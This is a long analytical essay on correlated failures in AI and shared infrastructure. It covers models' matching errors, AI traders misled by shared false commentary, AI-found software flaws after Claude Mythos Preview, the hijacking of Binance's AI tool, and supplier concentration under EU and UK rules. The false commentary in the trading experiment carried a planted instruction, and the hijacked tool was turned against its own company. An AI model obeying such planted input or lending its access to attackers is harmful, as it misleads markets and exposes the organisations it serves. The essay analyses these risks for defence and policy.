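*Language models*, the AI systems that read and write text, also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared over 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

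Models from the same company tended to agree more, but accurate models made highly similar errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The similarity among accurate models matters because most organisations want the most accurate model they can get.

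*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample answered incorrectly. Each question had nine wrong options. If the models had chosen among these at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular wrong answer. The actual share ranged fairly evenly from 23% to 100% across the questions. Some of that agreement may come from errors in the answer key, where the models agreed on a correct answer that was marked wrong.

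Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, found much less evidence of shared flaws. Zinner compared 395 models on 27,842 questions, using a measure that is zero when two models fail together no more often than their separate error rates imply. The median was 0.498, which looks like strong dependence, but after Zinner adjusted for the difficulty of each question, the median remaining correlation was −0.018, which is practically zero.

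Models can fail together simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half of all questions are easy, and each model gets 10% of them wrong. The other half are hard, and each model gets 70% wrong. Each model's overall error rate is then 40%. If failures were independent across all the questions, two models would both fail on 16% of them, and ten models would all fail on about 0.01%. In fact, two models both fail on 25%, and ten all fail on 1.4%, which is more than a hundred times as often as under independence, even though no two models share a particular flaw. The hard questions have the same effect as the bad years in the mortgage example, when every borrower was more likely to default.

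However, Zinner's adjustment estimates how hard a question is from the models' own results. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard, and the adjustment will remove the blind spot's effect along with that of genuine difficulty. The result is therefore good evidence against strong flaws shared within separate groups of models, but weaker evidence against a flaw common to all of them.

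Zinner does not present this result as proof of independence. Only 3,253 of the 77,815 possible pairs of models had answered enough of the same questions to compare. A test of ten models on 1,500 new questions still showed a small positive dependence of 0.068 after the adjustment.

Kim and colleagues' result can also be right, because they measured something different, namely how often two models that are both wrong choose the same answer. A question's difficulty explains why both models get it wrong, but not why their wrong answers match, unless one of the wrong options is especially tempting.

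Models can also fail together because they receive the same bad input. When Zinner gave them severely conflicting instructions, joint failures rose about 4.3-fold, though the test didn't measure how often such conflicts occur in practice. The effect of deliberately wrong evidence was less certain, and for a group of recent models the results were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

The right remedy depends on why the models err together.

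| Cause of the joint errors | Does another model help? | More useful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The question is hard for every model | Not much | Give the case to a person or obtain better information |
| The models share a particular flaw | Yes, if the new model doesn't have it | Find the flaw and correct it |
| Every model receives the same bad input | Not much | Check the input before any model uses it |

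A bank whose models struggle with self-employed borrowers will gain little from buying another model if the application form leaves out the information that matters. If the models instead misread tax records in the same way, a model without that flaw could catch many of the mistakes. Choosing a different company is not a reliable way to find such a model, because in Zinner's data the groups of models that failed together hardly matched the companies that made them. In two tests, replacing one of the models reduced joint failures more than giving the models different sources of evidence, the opposite of what Zinner expected.

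When models fail together because a task is hard, the people affected can be hurt as badly as when the models share a flaw. If ten banks face the same unfamiliar situation on the same day, such as valuing loans after an unprecedented event, their models may all be wrong even without a shared flaw, and the losses would still come at the same time.

### Language models in a simulated market

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), seven language models chose what to trade in 64 scenarios. Ross and colleagues subtracted the part of each decision that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value, then compared the rest, which included reactions to recent price trends and analysts' opinions.

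The more capable two models were on general tests, the more alike these remaining decisions were. Whether the same company made both models had no significant effect. But seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the finding needs to be tested on more models.

This similarity limits what diversification can achieve. If σ² is the variance of one model's remaining decisions and ρ is the average correlation between models, the variance of the average of N models is

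ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N.

Only the second term shrinks as N grows. Ross and colleagues estimate σ² at 0.021 and ρσ² at 0.010, so averaging ten models reduces the variance from 0.021 to about 0.011, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.010.

They then let models trade in a simulated market for one share, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Each market used only one kind of model, and the other traders bought and sold at random. The price stayed closer to the true value when more of the traders were models, because the models acted alike and correctly bought when the share was cheap and sold when it was expensive.

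The result reversed when every model received the same commentary, which contained the false claim that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. When only models traded, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model trading, moved the price in the right direction only 42% of the time, whereas all the models did so every time without the false commentary.

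The experiment shows that a shared false signal can make a helpful similarity harmful, but its design made that outcome likely. The commentary included an instruction to trade on the lower value, and no trader had better information. In a real market, someone who knew the true value could profit by buying from the models, which would push the price back up.

### Why more AI suppliers may not prevent a sell-off

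*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a market in which AI assistants manage clients' savings, reading the news and trading without waiting for a periodic review. The simulated assistants follow fixed rules and are not language models. Kohli takes the correlation between different companies' models from Ross and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

If millions of clients receive similar advice, they may behave like a handful of investors. Kohli calculates the number of truly independent opinions as

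N = 1/[(1 − h)(ρ + (1 − ρ)H)].

Here *h* is the share of each opinion that depends on the individual client, ρ is the correlation between different companies' models, and *H* is the chance that two random clients use the same company. One company had about 80% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which makes *H* about 0.66. With *h* = 0.4 and ρ = 0.48, the clients' opinions are equivalent to 2.0 independent opinions, however many clients there are. Dividing the clients among very many small companies would raise this number only to 3.5.

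In Kohli's simulations, having more suppliers did almost nothing to reduce the risk of a market-wide sell-off. Spreading clients evenly over ten suppliers changed the largest five-day falls caused by the assistants by +0.2%, with a margin of error of 5%. Opinions about particular shares mostly move money from one share to another, so similar opinions cause crowding in some shares but little selling of the market as a whole.

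Market-wide selling came mainly from automatic safety rules. Some assistants reduced a client's investments when the market became more volatile, and others did so when the client's losses passed a limit. Because they checked these rules every day and traded immediately, the largest falls they caused were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as those caused by a traditional automated adviser. The traditional adviser had the same opinions but reviewed each client only about once a month, on different days for different clients.

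Kohli reduced these falls by 63% with three changes: giving clients' rules different settings, spreading trades over five days and limiting the assistants' total daily trading when it became unusually large. Clients were no worse off on average. This kind of diversity is easier to add than different AI models, just as rearranging a program's memory adds some diversity among computers that run the same operating system.

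Little of the simultaneous selling seems to have been a cascade. The assistants sold mostly because they all responded to the same rise in volatility. Even in a version of the model that made cascades easier, Kohli's estimate of the propagation ratio λ reached only 0.06, which gives an amplification of about 1.06.

That reassuring result depends partly on how the model treats prices. In the main version, quadrupling sales only doubles the fall in price, so each extra sale lowers the price less than the last. Kohli bases this on earlier research into how trades move prices, and also makes sales lower prices more in volatile markets. But the model has no separate traders who can decide to withdraw, as many did in the 2010 flash crash.

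Having more suppliers limits the damage from one supplier's mistake, but not from misinformation that misleads them all. When Kohli gave a false pessimistic signal to the dominant supplier's model, the market fell by 1.05%. The same signal to one of ten equal suppliers lowered it by only 0.19%. When every supplier received the signal, prices fell by about 1.2% to 1.3%, whether one supplier dominated or ten were equal.

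Kohli also used real share prices from past crises to estimate how the assistants would have affected the market. If they had managed 10% of the market in 2020, the fall from peak to trough would have been 8.6 percentage points deeper. In 2008 it would have been about 1.5 points shallower, because the assistants would have sold early and bought back before the lowest point. These results are counterfactual, and Kohli acknowledges that such trading does not yet exist at scale.

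### Fund records and actual adoption

None of these experiments documents a real loss from AI models failing together. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, come closer to real markets by using 99.5 million holdings that 10,957 American investment managers reported between 2013 and 2024. They conclude that AI makes tail losses 18% to 54% larger, but these figures come from a model, not from observed losses. The model assumes that AI systems share errors and learn from prices that their earlier predictions influenced.

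Meng and Chen use the fund records to estimate that about 70% of managers use AI and that the correlation between AI signals is about 0.60. They combine these figures with an estimate of how strongly predictions feed back into prices to get a coupling, *r*, of between 0.15 and 0.35. The multiplier is 1/(1 − *r*), which ranges from 1.18 to 1.54. This is the formula for the amplification factor in a cascade, with *r* in place of λ.

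Meng and Chen's estimate of AI use is a weak point because they infer it from how similar the managers' portfolios have become. Portfolios can also converge for other reasons, such as the growth of index funds.

Meng and Chen's most direct test compares the spread of managers' returns in calm and stressed markets. Among managers they classify as AI users, the spread was 1.08 times as wide in stressed markets as in calm ones, not a significant change. Among the others, it was 1.41 times as wide. One would expect this if AI users make the same errors in both kinds of market, but Meng and Chen note that quarterly data covering few crises can't settle the question.

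Shares in the ride-hailing company Lyft once jumped 67% in after-hours trading because of a typing error. Many traders or programs seem to have reacted to the same bad input, but this doesn't show that they relied on the same AI model.

On 18 November 2026, the European Central Bank (ECB) published *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the article describes growing use of AI by banks and asset managers for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management. It warns that institutions may share risks even if they use AI for different tasks, because they depend on the same few model and cloud companies. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), in which the article appeared, also warns of "heavy reliance on a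 small cluster of third-party providers".

About 20% of businesses in the European Union used some form of AI in 2025, about 6.5 percentage points more than the year before. The ECB article also cites figures from the AI company Anthropic, which show that the share of tasks users delegated outright to its Claude model, instead of working through them with it, rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August.

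These figures show that AI use is spreading, but not how many banks use the same model for the same kind of decision. The article calls for better data on AI use and closer supervision of the most important suppliers.

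## AI that finds flaws in shared software: Mythos and its aftermath in 2026

Shared AI models can lead many organisations into the same mistake without an attack, but AI can also help people find and attack flaws in the ordinary software that organisations share. On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but gave selected companies and open-source developers access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools.

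The announcement revived the argument about concentrated risk because shared software had been safer while its flaws were hard to find. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the European Union's whole financial system, describes the change in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). Finding a critical flaw in commercial software used to take skilled specialists a long time, and banks could deal with the worst flaws as they appeared. If a model can find such flaws easily, every user of the same component loses that protection at the same time.

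### What Mythos found

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how Anthropic used the model to search for flaws.

1. The model ranks a program's files by how likely each is to contain a flaw.
2. Many copies of the model work at the same time, each on a different file.
3. Each copy reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be and runs the program to test the guess.
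4. A copy that finds a flaw writes a report with a demonstration.
5. Another copy checks whether the flaw is real and important.

The oldest flaw described had been in OpenBSD for 27 years, even though the operating system is known for its security. It let an attacker crash machines over the network. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

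Another flaw had been present for 16 years in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service uses. FFmpeg numbers the sections of each picture, and it had reserved one very high number to mean "no section". If a picture had enough sections, a real one would get that number, and FFmpeg would write data in the wrong place. Ordinary videos have only a handful of sections per picture, which helps explain why years of automated testing had missed the flaw. Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw would be hard to turn into a useful attack.

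Mythos was also much better than its predecessor at turning flaws into attacks. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, the earlier model produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers without security training asked it to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete attack by morning.

These are a company's figures about its own product, but outside tests support them. The UK's AI Security Institute plants flaws in test systems and measures how often a model can find and exploit them. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos succeeded in 68.6% of the expert-level tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a few weeks later, succeeded in 71.4%, so the ability was not confined to one company.

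Mythos raised the chance that somebody would find flaws already in the software, such as the one that everyone running OpenBSD had been exposed to for 27 years. In the beta-factor model, this increases the probability of the common cause, and the probability that every copy fails together rises in roughly the same proportion. The added risk is serious, but it does not involve a cascade.

### The IMF's argument about scale

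Adrian and colleagues base their argument on the fact that banks, exchanges and payment systems use many of the same operating systems, open-source libraries and cloud services. An attacker who finds a flaw in one of these can quickly use it against many institutions. AI speeds up both the search for flaws and the attacks, even without new techniques, so incidents that once hit one bank at a time could hit many together.

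The argument so far is about common-cause failure, but Adrian and colleagues add that tightly coupled operations, old systems and poor knowledge of dependencies can spread the first disruption to other institutions and to markets. The IMF also warns of cash shortages and fire sales if several institutions fail at once. Adrian and colleagues cite a technical fault in the Bank of England's payment system in 2023 and an outage of the euro area's TARGET payment services in February 2025 as evidence of such spillovers. These incidents show that an operational failure can disturb financial markets, but not that the losses grow as they spread.

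The ESRB distinguishes "systematic" risk, in which attackers hit many institutions independently, from "systemic" risk, in which the attacks together impair the financial system. Most past incidents were neither, because they affected one institution and left the wider system working.

In May, the IMF said the danger was still limited because few people had access to the most capable models and because specialised financial software, whose code was not public, was harder to attack than open-source software. It expected both protections to weaken, and the first did so quickly. The European Central Bank (ECB) returned to the subject in November in *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn and co-authors, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026), it found that Chinese models had matched Mythos on simpler security tests within four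 months, though only the most advanced models could pass the harder tests. Users can often download and modify the Chinese models, so a company cannot easily withdraw them.

The second protection was already incomplete in April, because Carlini and colleagues had used Mythos to find ways to attack programs whose source code was secret.

Defenders also have less time once an attacker is inside. Adrian and colleagues cite CrowdStrike's estimate that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine to others on the same network, 65% less than a year earlier. CrowdStrike sells protection against such intruders, so it benefits when the danger looks serious. If the figure is roughly right, a response that takes an hour, as it took to block Slammer, will often come too late to confine an attack to one machine.

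### What an attack costs

Aldasoro and colleagues, writing for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, calculate the cost of an AI-run attack. A complete attack uses about 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for. This would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos, about a fifth as much with several other leading models, and $50 to $100 with the cheapest.

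Lower costs make smaller targets worth attacking. If an attack has a 1% chance of success and each attempt costs $10,000, a success must bring in $1 million for the attacker to break even. If a cheaper model cuts the cost to $100 per attempt, a success needs to bring in only $10,000, which could make a small business a profitable target. However, this assumes that the cheaper model succeeds as often as the expensive one, and a low token price doesn't show that it can complete the attack at all.

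Defenders can use the same models, but Aldasoro and colleagues think the costs may still favour attackers. A defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. Defenders also have to keep services running and test changes before installing them, whereas a criminal loses little by accidentally breaking a stranger's computer.

Shared software creates another incentive problem. Suppose 1,000 banks use the same library, and a hidden flaw in it would cost each of them $1,000 on average. Searching for the flaw costs $20,000. No bank would pay for the search on its own, although the banks together would save $1 million. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore want institutions to coordinate their searches and share what they find.

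Carlini and colleagues, the ESRB and the ECB authors all think attackers may have the advantage at first. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, because they can use AI to remove flaws before they release new code. They compare AI to *fuzzers*, programs that feed software random data to make it crash. Fuzzers are now a standard tool for defenders, though people once feared they would help attackers. The ESRB also expects defenders to benefit more eventually.

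Records of attacks are too patchy to show whether attackers or defenders are ahead. The ECB article uses a database of publicly reported attacks that involve politics or critical infrastructure. The database leaves out much ransomware, and its operators widened their criteria in February 2023, which may explain part of the later rise in recorded attacks.

### What the 2026 figures show

Each publicly recorded software flaw has an identifier, called a CVE, and a severity score of up to 10. A flaw that scores 9 or more is critical. Aldasoro and colleagues count about seven new critical flaws a day from 2018 to 2021, 10 a day from 2022 to 2025 and almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026.

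The last period is only seven weeks long and starts before Mythos's announcement. The count also depends on the amount of software that companies write and how many people look for flaws in it. Still, later figures show that the rise was more than a brief peak. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the number of flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

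VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%. At that rate, doubling the total from 50,000 to 100,000 flaws doubles the number exploited from about 700 to 1,400. If the additional flaws had made one another more dangerous, the exploited share might also have risen, but so far it has not.

The share for 2026 could still rise, because attackers have had less time to use flaws recorded in October than those recorded in January, and investigators may take months to notice an attack. The figure also counts every exploited flaw equally, although one flaw in a library like Log4j can expose more organisations than a thousand flaws in programs that hardly anyone uses.

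Twice as many exploited flaws could also do more than twice the harm. Suppose a bank's main payment supplier and its backup each have a 1% chance of being knocked out by an attack on any given day. If the attacks are independent, both are down on one day in 10,000. If each chance doubles to 2%, both are down on four days in 10,000, which is four times as often, even without a shared flaw or a cascade.

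Attackers can also combine flaws. In one of Carlini and colleagues' examples, Mythos joined four flaws into a single attack on a browser. Doubling the number of flaws from 100 to 200 increases the number of possible pairs about fourfold, from 4,950 to 19,900. Most pairs are useless because the flaws are in unrelated programs or neither makes the other easier to exploit. But combining flaws is one way attacks could grow faster than the number of flaws, and the share of flaws that are exploited would be a good measure to check for this.

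Mythos accounts for only a small part of the published increase. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. Flaws that other companies found with Mythos may not be credited to Anthropic, and other AI tools were finding flaws too. Attackers had exploited two of the 442, compared with about six expected at the general rate of 1.4%. Early reporting may have helped, but the numbers are so small that the difference could also be chance.

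### One patch for everyone, if somebody writes it

An attack on a shared component can reach more users, but a single correction by its developers can also protect all of them. If ten programs do the same job, somebody has to search all ten and correct each one separately. Counts of flaws do not measure this advantage of shared components.

Aldasoro and colleagues found that Firefox's monthly security fixes rose sixfold after the announcement of Mythos. They don't know whether the higher rate will last, because it could fall again once the developers have fixed the old flaws. Firefox is maintained by an organisation that can fix many flaws quickly and send the fixes to users.

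Many open-source components depend on volunteers with much less time. Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws it reports to such projects. The table compares the counts in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) with VulnCheck's counts from two months later.

| Anthropic's open-source findings | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
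| Entries in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

In two months, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 possible flaws to its ledger but only 15 fixes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that the ledger listed 5,087 findings as disclosed. The total of 217 fixes is equal to about 4% of that number. Measured against all 37,966 possible flaws, the repair rate is 0.6%, but this is misleading because nobody had yet checked most of them.

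Even the 4% figure was probably too low. Anthropic had confirmed 629 fixes by the end of November, about 12% of the 5,087, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Developers are unlikely to have sped up that much within a month, so the ledger had probably missed many earlier repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger covers only open-source projects. If Microsoft or Cisco uses Mythos to find a flaw in its own software and quietly fixes it, the flaw never appears in the ledger.

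The backlog is still large, and Anthropic names human checking as the bottleneck in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Outside reviewers had examined 5,008 possible flaws by 26 August and 6,376 by 2 November, which is about 20 a day between those dates. At that rate, examining the remaining 31,590 would take more than four years, even if Anthropic found no more. During roughly the same two months, Anthropic found possible flaws almost nine times as fast as reviewers checked them.

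Anthropic's new scanning service for open-source projects moves some of the checking to the developers who receive the reports. Reviewers confirmed 94% of the flaws they examined, but VulnCheck found that the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. If that happens often, false reports will take up time that volunteers need for real repairs.

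An unrepaired flaw is dangerous only if an attacker finds it too. The 1,654 duplicates suggest that separate searches often reach the same flaws, though some may be flaws that Anthropic's own model found twice. Secrecy therefore protects users less as more people obtain capable models. Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws in January 2027, whereas the ESRB describes periods of up to 90 days as common. A shorter deadline puts pressure on slow developers, but it could also make flaws public before volunteers can fix them.

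### When a patch shows attackers where to look

Once a patch is published, attackers can also compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, call the time between a patch's release and its installation the "patch gap" and attribute a large share of real harm to it. The ESRB warns that AI can cut the time between a patch's release and widespread attacks from weeks to hours.

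This makes the staged releases that would have limited the CrowdStrike outage harder to use. Suppose a company sends a security patch to 1% of its customers on Monday and to the rest on Friday. If attackers need a month to work out an attack, all customers have the patch in time, but if they need six hours, 99% of customers are exposed for most of the week. If the company instead sends the patch to everyone on Monday and it contains a mistake, all its customers' systems may crash together.

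The ESRB expects hurried patching to cause more outages. But the stages can be shorter. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed machines almost at once, so even a one-hour trial would probably have revealed the problem.

### LiteLLM and Binance

In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets a program use AI models from many companies through one interface. Two firms that deliberately chose different AI models could still both use LiteLLM. Thapa and colleagues count such libraries as part of the AI supply chain, and warn that compromising a component like this can expose otherwise independent organisations at the same time.

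If attackers put harmful code into a library, it directly hits every organisation that installs the affected version. That is a common-cause failure, as with the doctored update that spread NotPetya. A cascade could follow if the code steals passwords and the attackers use them to enter systems that never ran the library. Measuring the amplification factor would require data on losses in both groups. Download counts would not be enough, because some people who downloaded the library never ran the affected version and others had limited what it could reach.

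The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October was a different kind of attack. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (The Record, 2026) reports that the US government attributes the theft of about $6.3 billion to North Korea. According to Futurism's account of Binance's own investigation, the attackers prepared for months, holding sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

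The tool belonged to Binance. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the other steps needed no AI. In his view, the attack was new because the victim had AI, not because the attacker did. An AI tool that can act inside a company is useful because of the access the company gives it. Anyone who takes control of the tool may be able to use that access, even if a security scan would find no flaw in the underlying model.

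The sum is more than three times the direct loss that Crosignani and colleagues attributed to NotPetya's eight large victims. Yet a large theft from one company is stronger evidence of concentrated value than of spreading failure. The known facts don't show that other exchanges had the same weakness or failed because Binance lost money. If other companies give similar tools the same wide access, the weakness could become common. Adrian and colleagues recommend dividing networks into separate parts and limiting what each user can reach. These limits would also reduce what an attacker gains by hijacking an AI tool.

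### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, may be the most widely shared component. Competing companies can write their programs separately but still use the same published methods, because their products have to communicate. Geer and Schneier had both pointed out that a common standard can be a monoculture.

Most security flaws in cryptographic software are mistakes in one program, which its developers can patch. But a weakness in the mathematical method affects every correct program that uses the method. Running Windows in one office and Linux in another would give no protection against such a weakness.

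The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, says the two companies found cryptographic weaknesses and told the US government about them. They judge that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

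A weakness can be real but useless to an attacker. Suppose a code takes 2¹²⁸ steps to break, and somebody discovers a method that takes 2¹²⁰. The new method is 256 times faster, but a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would still need about 42 billion years. The companies' reassurance is therefore plausible, but outsiders can't check it while the findings are secret, and secrecy will protect people only until somebody else makes the same discovery.

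If researchers broke a common cryptographic method in practice, it would be harder to fix than an ordinary flaw. Both sides of a conversation have to switch to a new method, and some old devices can't be updated. Even after everyone had switched, an attacker could still read encrypted messages recorded earlier. Computers also use cryptography to check that an update comes from its maker, so if that check failed, people could no longer fully trust the updates that normally deliver repairs.

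Some methods rely on different mathematical problems, so a weakness in one need not affect another. An organisation that can replace its method quickly, or that combines two unrelated ones, is much safer than one that has built a single method into equipment it can't change.

### From widespread failure to catastrophe

Some people go further and argue that failures in shared systems could threaten civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki cite assessments, including the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as identifying cyber capability and society's resilience as important to evaluate. That is a good reason to measure both, but it is a much weaker claim than a prediction of collapse.

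Sienicki and Sienicki examine what a complete argument would need. They define three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and the loss of people's influence over their future. For an outcome that follows a catastrophe, they describe a chain of this kind.

1. AI creates or contributes to a dangerous situation.
2. The situation has serious effects in the real world.
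3. The effects spread widely.
4. People fail to stop them.
5. The result is a catastrophe for civilisation.
6. Attempts to preserve or restore what was lost fail too.
7. The harm becomes permanent.

Correlated failures aren't enough to establish a cascade, nor is a cascade enough to establish permanent harm, because people may still repair the damage. Sienicki and Sienicki add that even a failure to recover during the observed period doesn't show that recovery is impossible.

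They don't treat the absence of a cascade as proof of safety either. A common cause could do enormous damage directly if it reached enough essential services. People could also lose their influence without any sudden disaster, by handing over more and more decisions.

The full chain is less likely than any single part of it, but how much less depends on whether the safeguards fail together. If each of the six transitions has a 50% chance of happening once the previous step has occurred, the chance of completing the chain is about 1.6%. If the same failure weakens several safeguards and raises each chance to 90%, the chance of completing the chain rises to about 53%. These numbers are illustrative, and Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate the real probability.

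A prolonged communications failure could connect the steps in this way. It would make an attack harder to stop and would also slow the repair of power stations and the delivery of supplies, as the loss of voice communications did on a small scale after the Iberian blackout. Evidence about recovery therefore matters as much as evidence about how many systems share a flaw. The 2026 counts of software flaws bear mainly on the first two steps and contain almost no information about whether hospitals could work for a month without their usual computers, or whether engineers could restore a power grid while the telephone network was down.

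## Concentrate and guard, or spread out: supplier choice and the EU and UK rules

A company choosing a supplier, or a government writing rules for suppliers, can deal with shared components by relying on a few large suppliers and guarding them closely, or by dividing the work among many. Financial regulators in the European Union and the United Kingdom have mostly chosen the first approach. It makes sense if large suppliers are much more reliable than small ones, but less sense the worse it is for all their customers to fail at once.

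### What having two suppliers can mean

Suppose two firms depend on suppliers that are each down 1% of the time, independently of each other.

| Arrangement | Each firm is down | At least one firm is down | Both firms are down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms use the same supplier | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Each firm uses a different supplier | 1% | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Each firm needs both suppliers | 1.99% | 1.99% | 1.99% |
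| Each firm can switch freely between the two | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The last three arrangements can all divide the business equally between two suppliers, so market shares alone don't show which is safest and which is most dangerous. If a bank keeps its accounts with one cloud company and its login system with another, its customers are locked out whenever either company fails. If the two companies are equally reliable, the bank would be safer using only one.

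Free switching is hard to achieve. A firm has to keep current copies of its data with both suppliers, and the supplier that still works needs room for all the customers who switch to it. Suppose two suppliers each serve 100 firms and have room for 120. If one fails, only 20 of its 100 customers can move. If ten suppliers each serve 20 firms and have room for 24, one failure displaces 20 firms, and the other nine suppliers have room for 36 more. Both markets have 20% spare room, but only the second can absorb the loss of a supplier. In the first, the displaced customers might also overload the remaining supplier and make it fail, which would turn a common-cause failure into a cascade.

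### When a large supplier is safer

Large suppliers can afford more specialists. Suppose one large supplier is down a fraction *q* of the time, while small ones are still down 1% of the time. Let the loss be 1 when one firm is down and *J* when both are.

If both firms use the large supplier, the average loss is *q* × *J*. If they use separate small suppliers, exactly one firm is down 1.98% of the time and both are down 0.01% of the time, so the average loss is 0.0198 + 0.0001 × *J*. The large supplier is therefore the better choice when

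q < 0.0001 + 0.0198/J.

| Loss when both firms are down (*J*) | An example of such firms | The large supplier must be down less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two firms on one production line, which either can stop | 1.99% |
| 2 | Two shops that each lose a day's sales | 1% |
| 4 | Two hospitals that take each other's patients in an emergency | 0.51% |
| 10 | Two payment systems that back each other up | 0.21% |

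If the large supplier is no more reliable than the small ones, separate suppliers are better for society whenever *J* is above 2, meaning that a joint failure does more harm than the same failures happening separately. The hospitals and payment systems meet this condition, but the shops don't. On the production line, a shared supplier is better even if it is somewhat less reliable, because with separate suppliers a failure at either one stops the line.

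The required reliability also rises with the number of customers. Suppose the loss grows with the square of the number of firms that are down, so ten down at once cause 100 times the loss of one. A supplier shared by ten firms must then be down less than about 0.11% of the time, and one shared by 100 firms less than about 0.02%. For comparison, the AWS disruption of October 2025 lasted 0.17% of a year. Small suppliers may be down less than the 1% of the time (88 hours a year) assumed here, which would make the requirement stricter still.

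Customers have little reason to apply this test, because each firm bears only its own losses. A large supplier that is down 0.5% of the time would halve the downtime of each payment system in the table, so it is attractive to both. But society's average loss would be more than twice as high as with two small suppliers.

### The regulator's dilemma

Banks face a similar conflict when they choose investments. Each bank wants to reduce its own chance of failure, while a regulator also cares about how many banks fail together. Beale and colleagues called this the regulator's dilemma in 2011.

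*Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) models two banks and two independent assets. Suppose each asset is equally likely to end up worth anything from $0 to $100, and a bank fails if its investments end up worth less than $10. If each bank holds a different asset, each has a 10% chance of failing, and there is a 1% chance that both fail.

If both banks instead hold half of each asset, a bank fails only if the two assets together end up worth less than $20, which has a probability of 2%. Each bank is now one-fifth as likely to fail. But because their holdings are identical, they always fail together, so the chance of losing both doubles from 1% to 2%.

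| How each bank divides its money between its main asset and the other | Each bank fails | At least one fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 60:40 | 2.1% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| 80:20 | 3.1% | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| 100:0 | 10% | 19% | 1.0% |

A bank that considers only its own risk chooses 50:50. That is also best for society if losing both banks costs exactly twice as much as losing one. If it costs more, the banks should differ at least a little, because a small difference hardly changes each bank's own risk but makes a joint failure less likely. Moving from 50:50 to 60:40, for instance, reduces the chance of a joint failure by a sixth. In this example, 60:40 is best if losing both banks costs 3.25 times as much as losing one, and 80:20 is best if it costs 17 times as much. Wagner likewise concludes that full diversification is undesirable once a systemic crisis has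 extra costs, and that the best amount of diversification may be very low.

Complete separation makes each bank five times more likely to fail, so it beats identical portfolios only if losing both banks costs more than 18 times as much as losing one. The simple condition for separate suppliers is not enough here because diversification makes each bank safer, while sharing a supplier of ordinary reliability has no such benefit.

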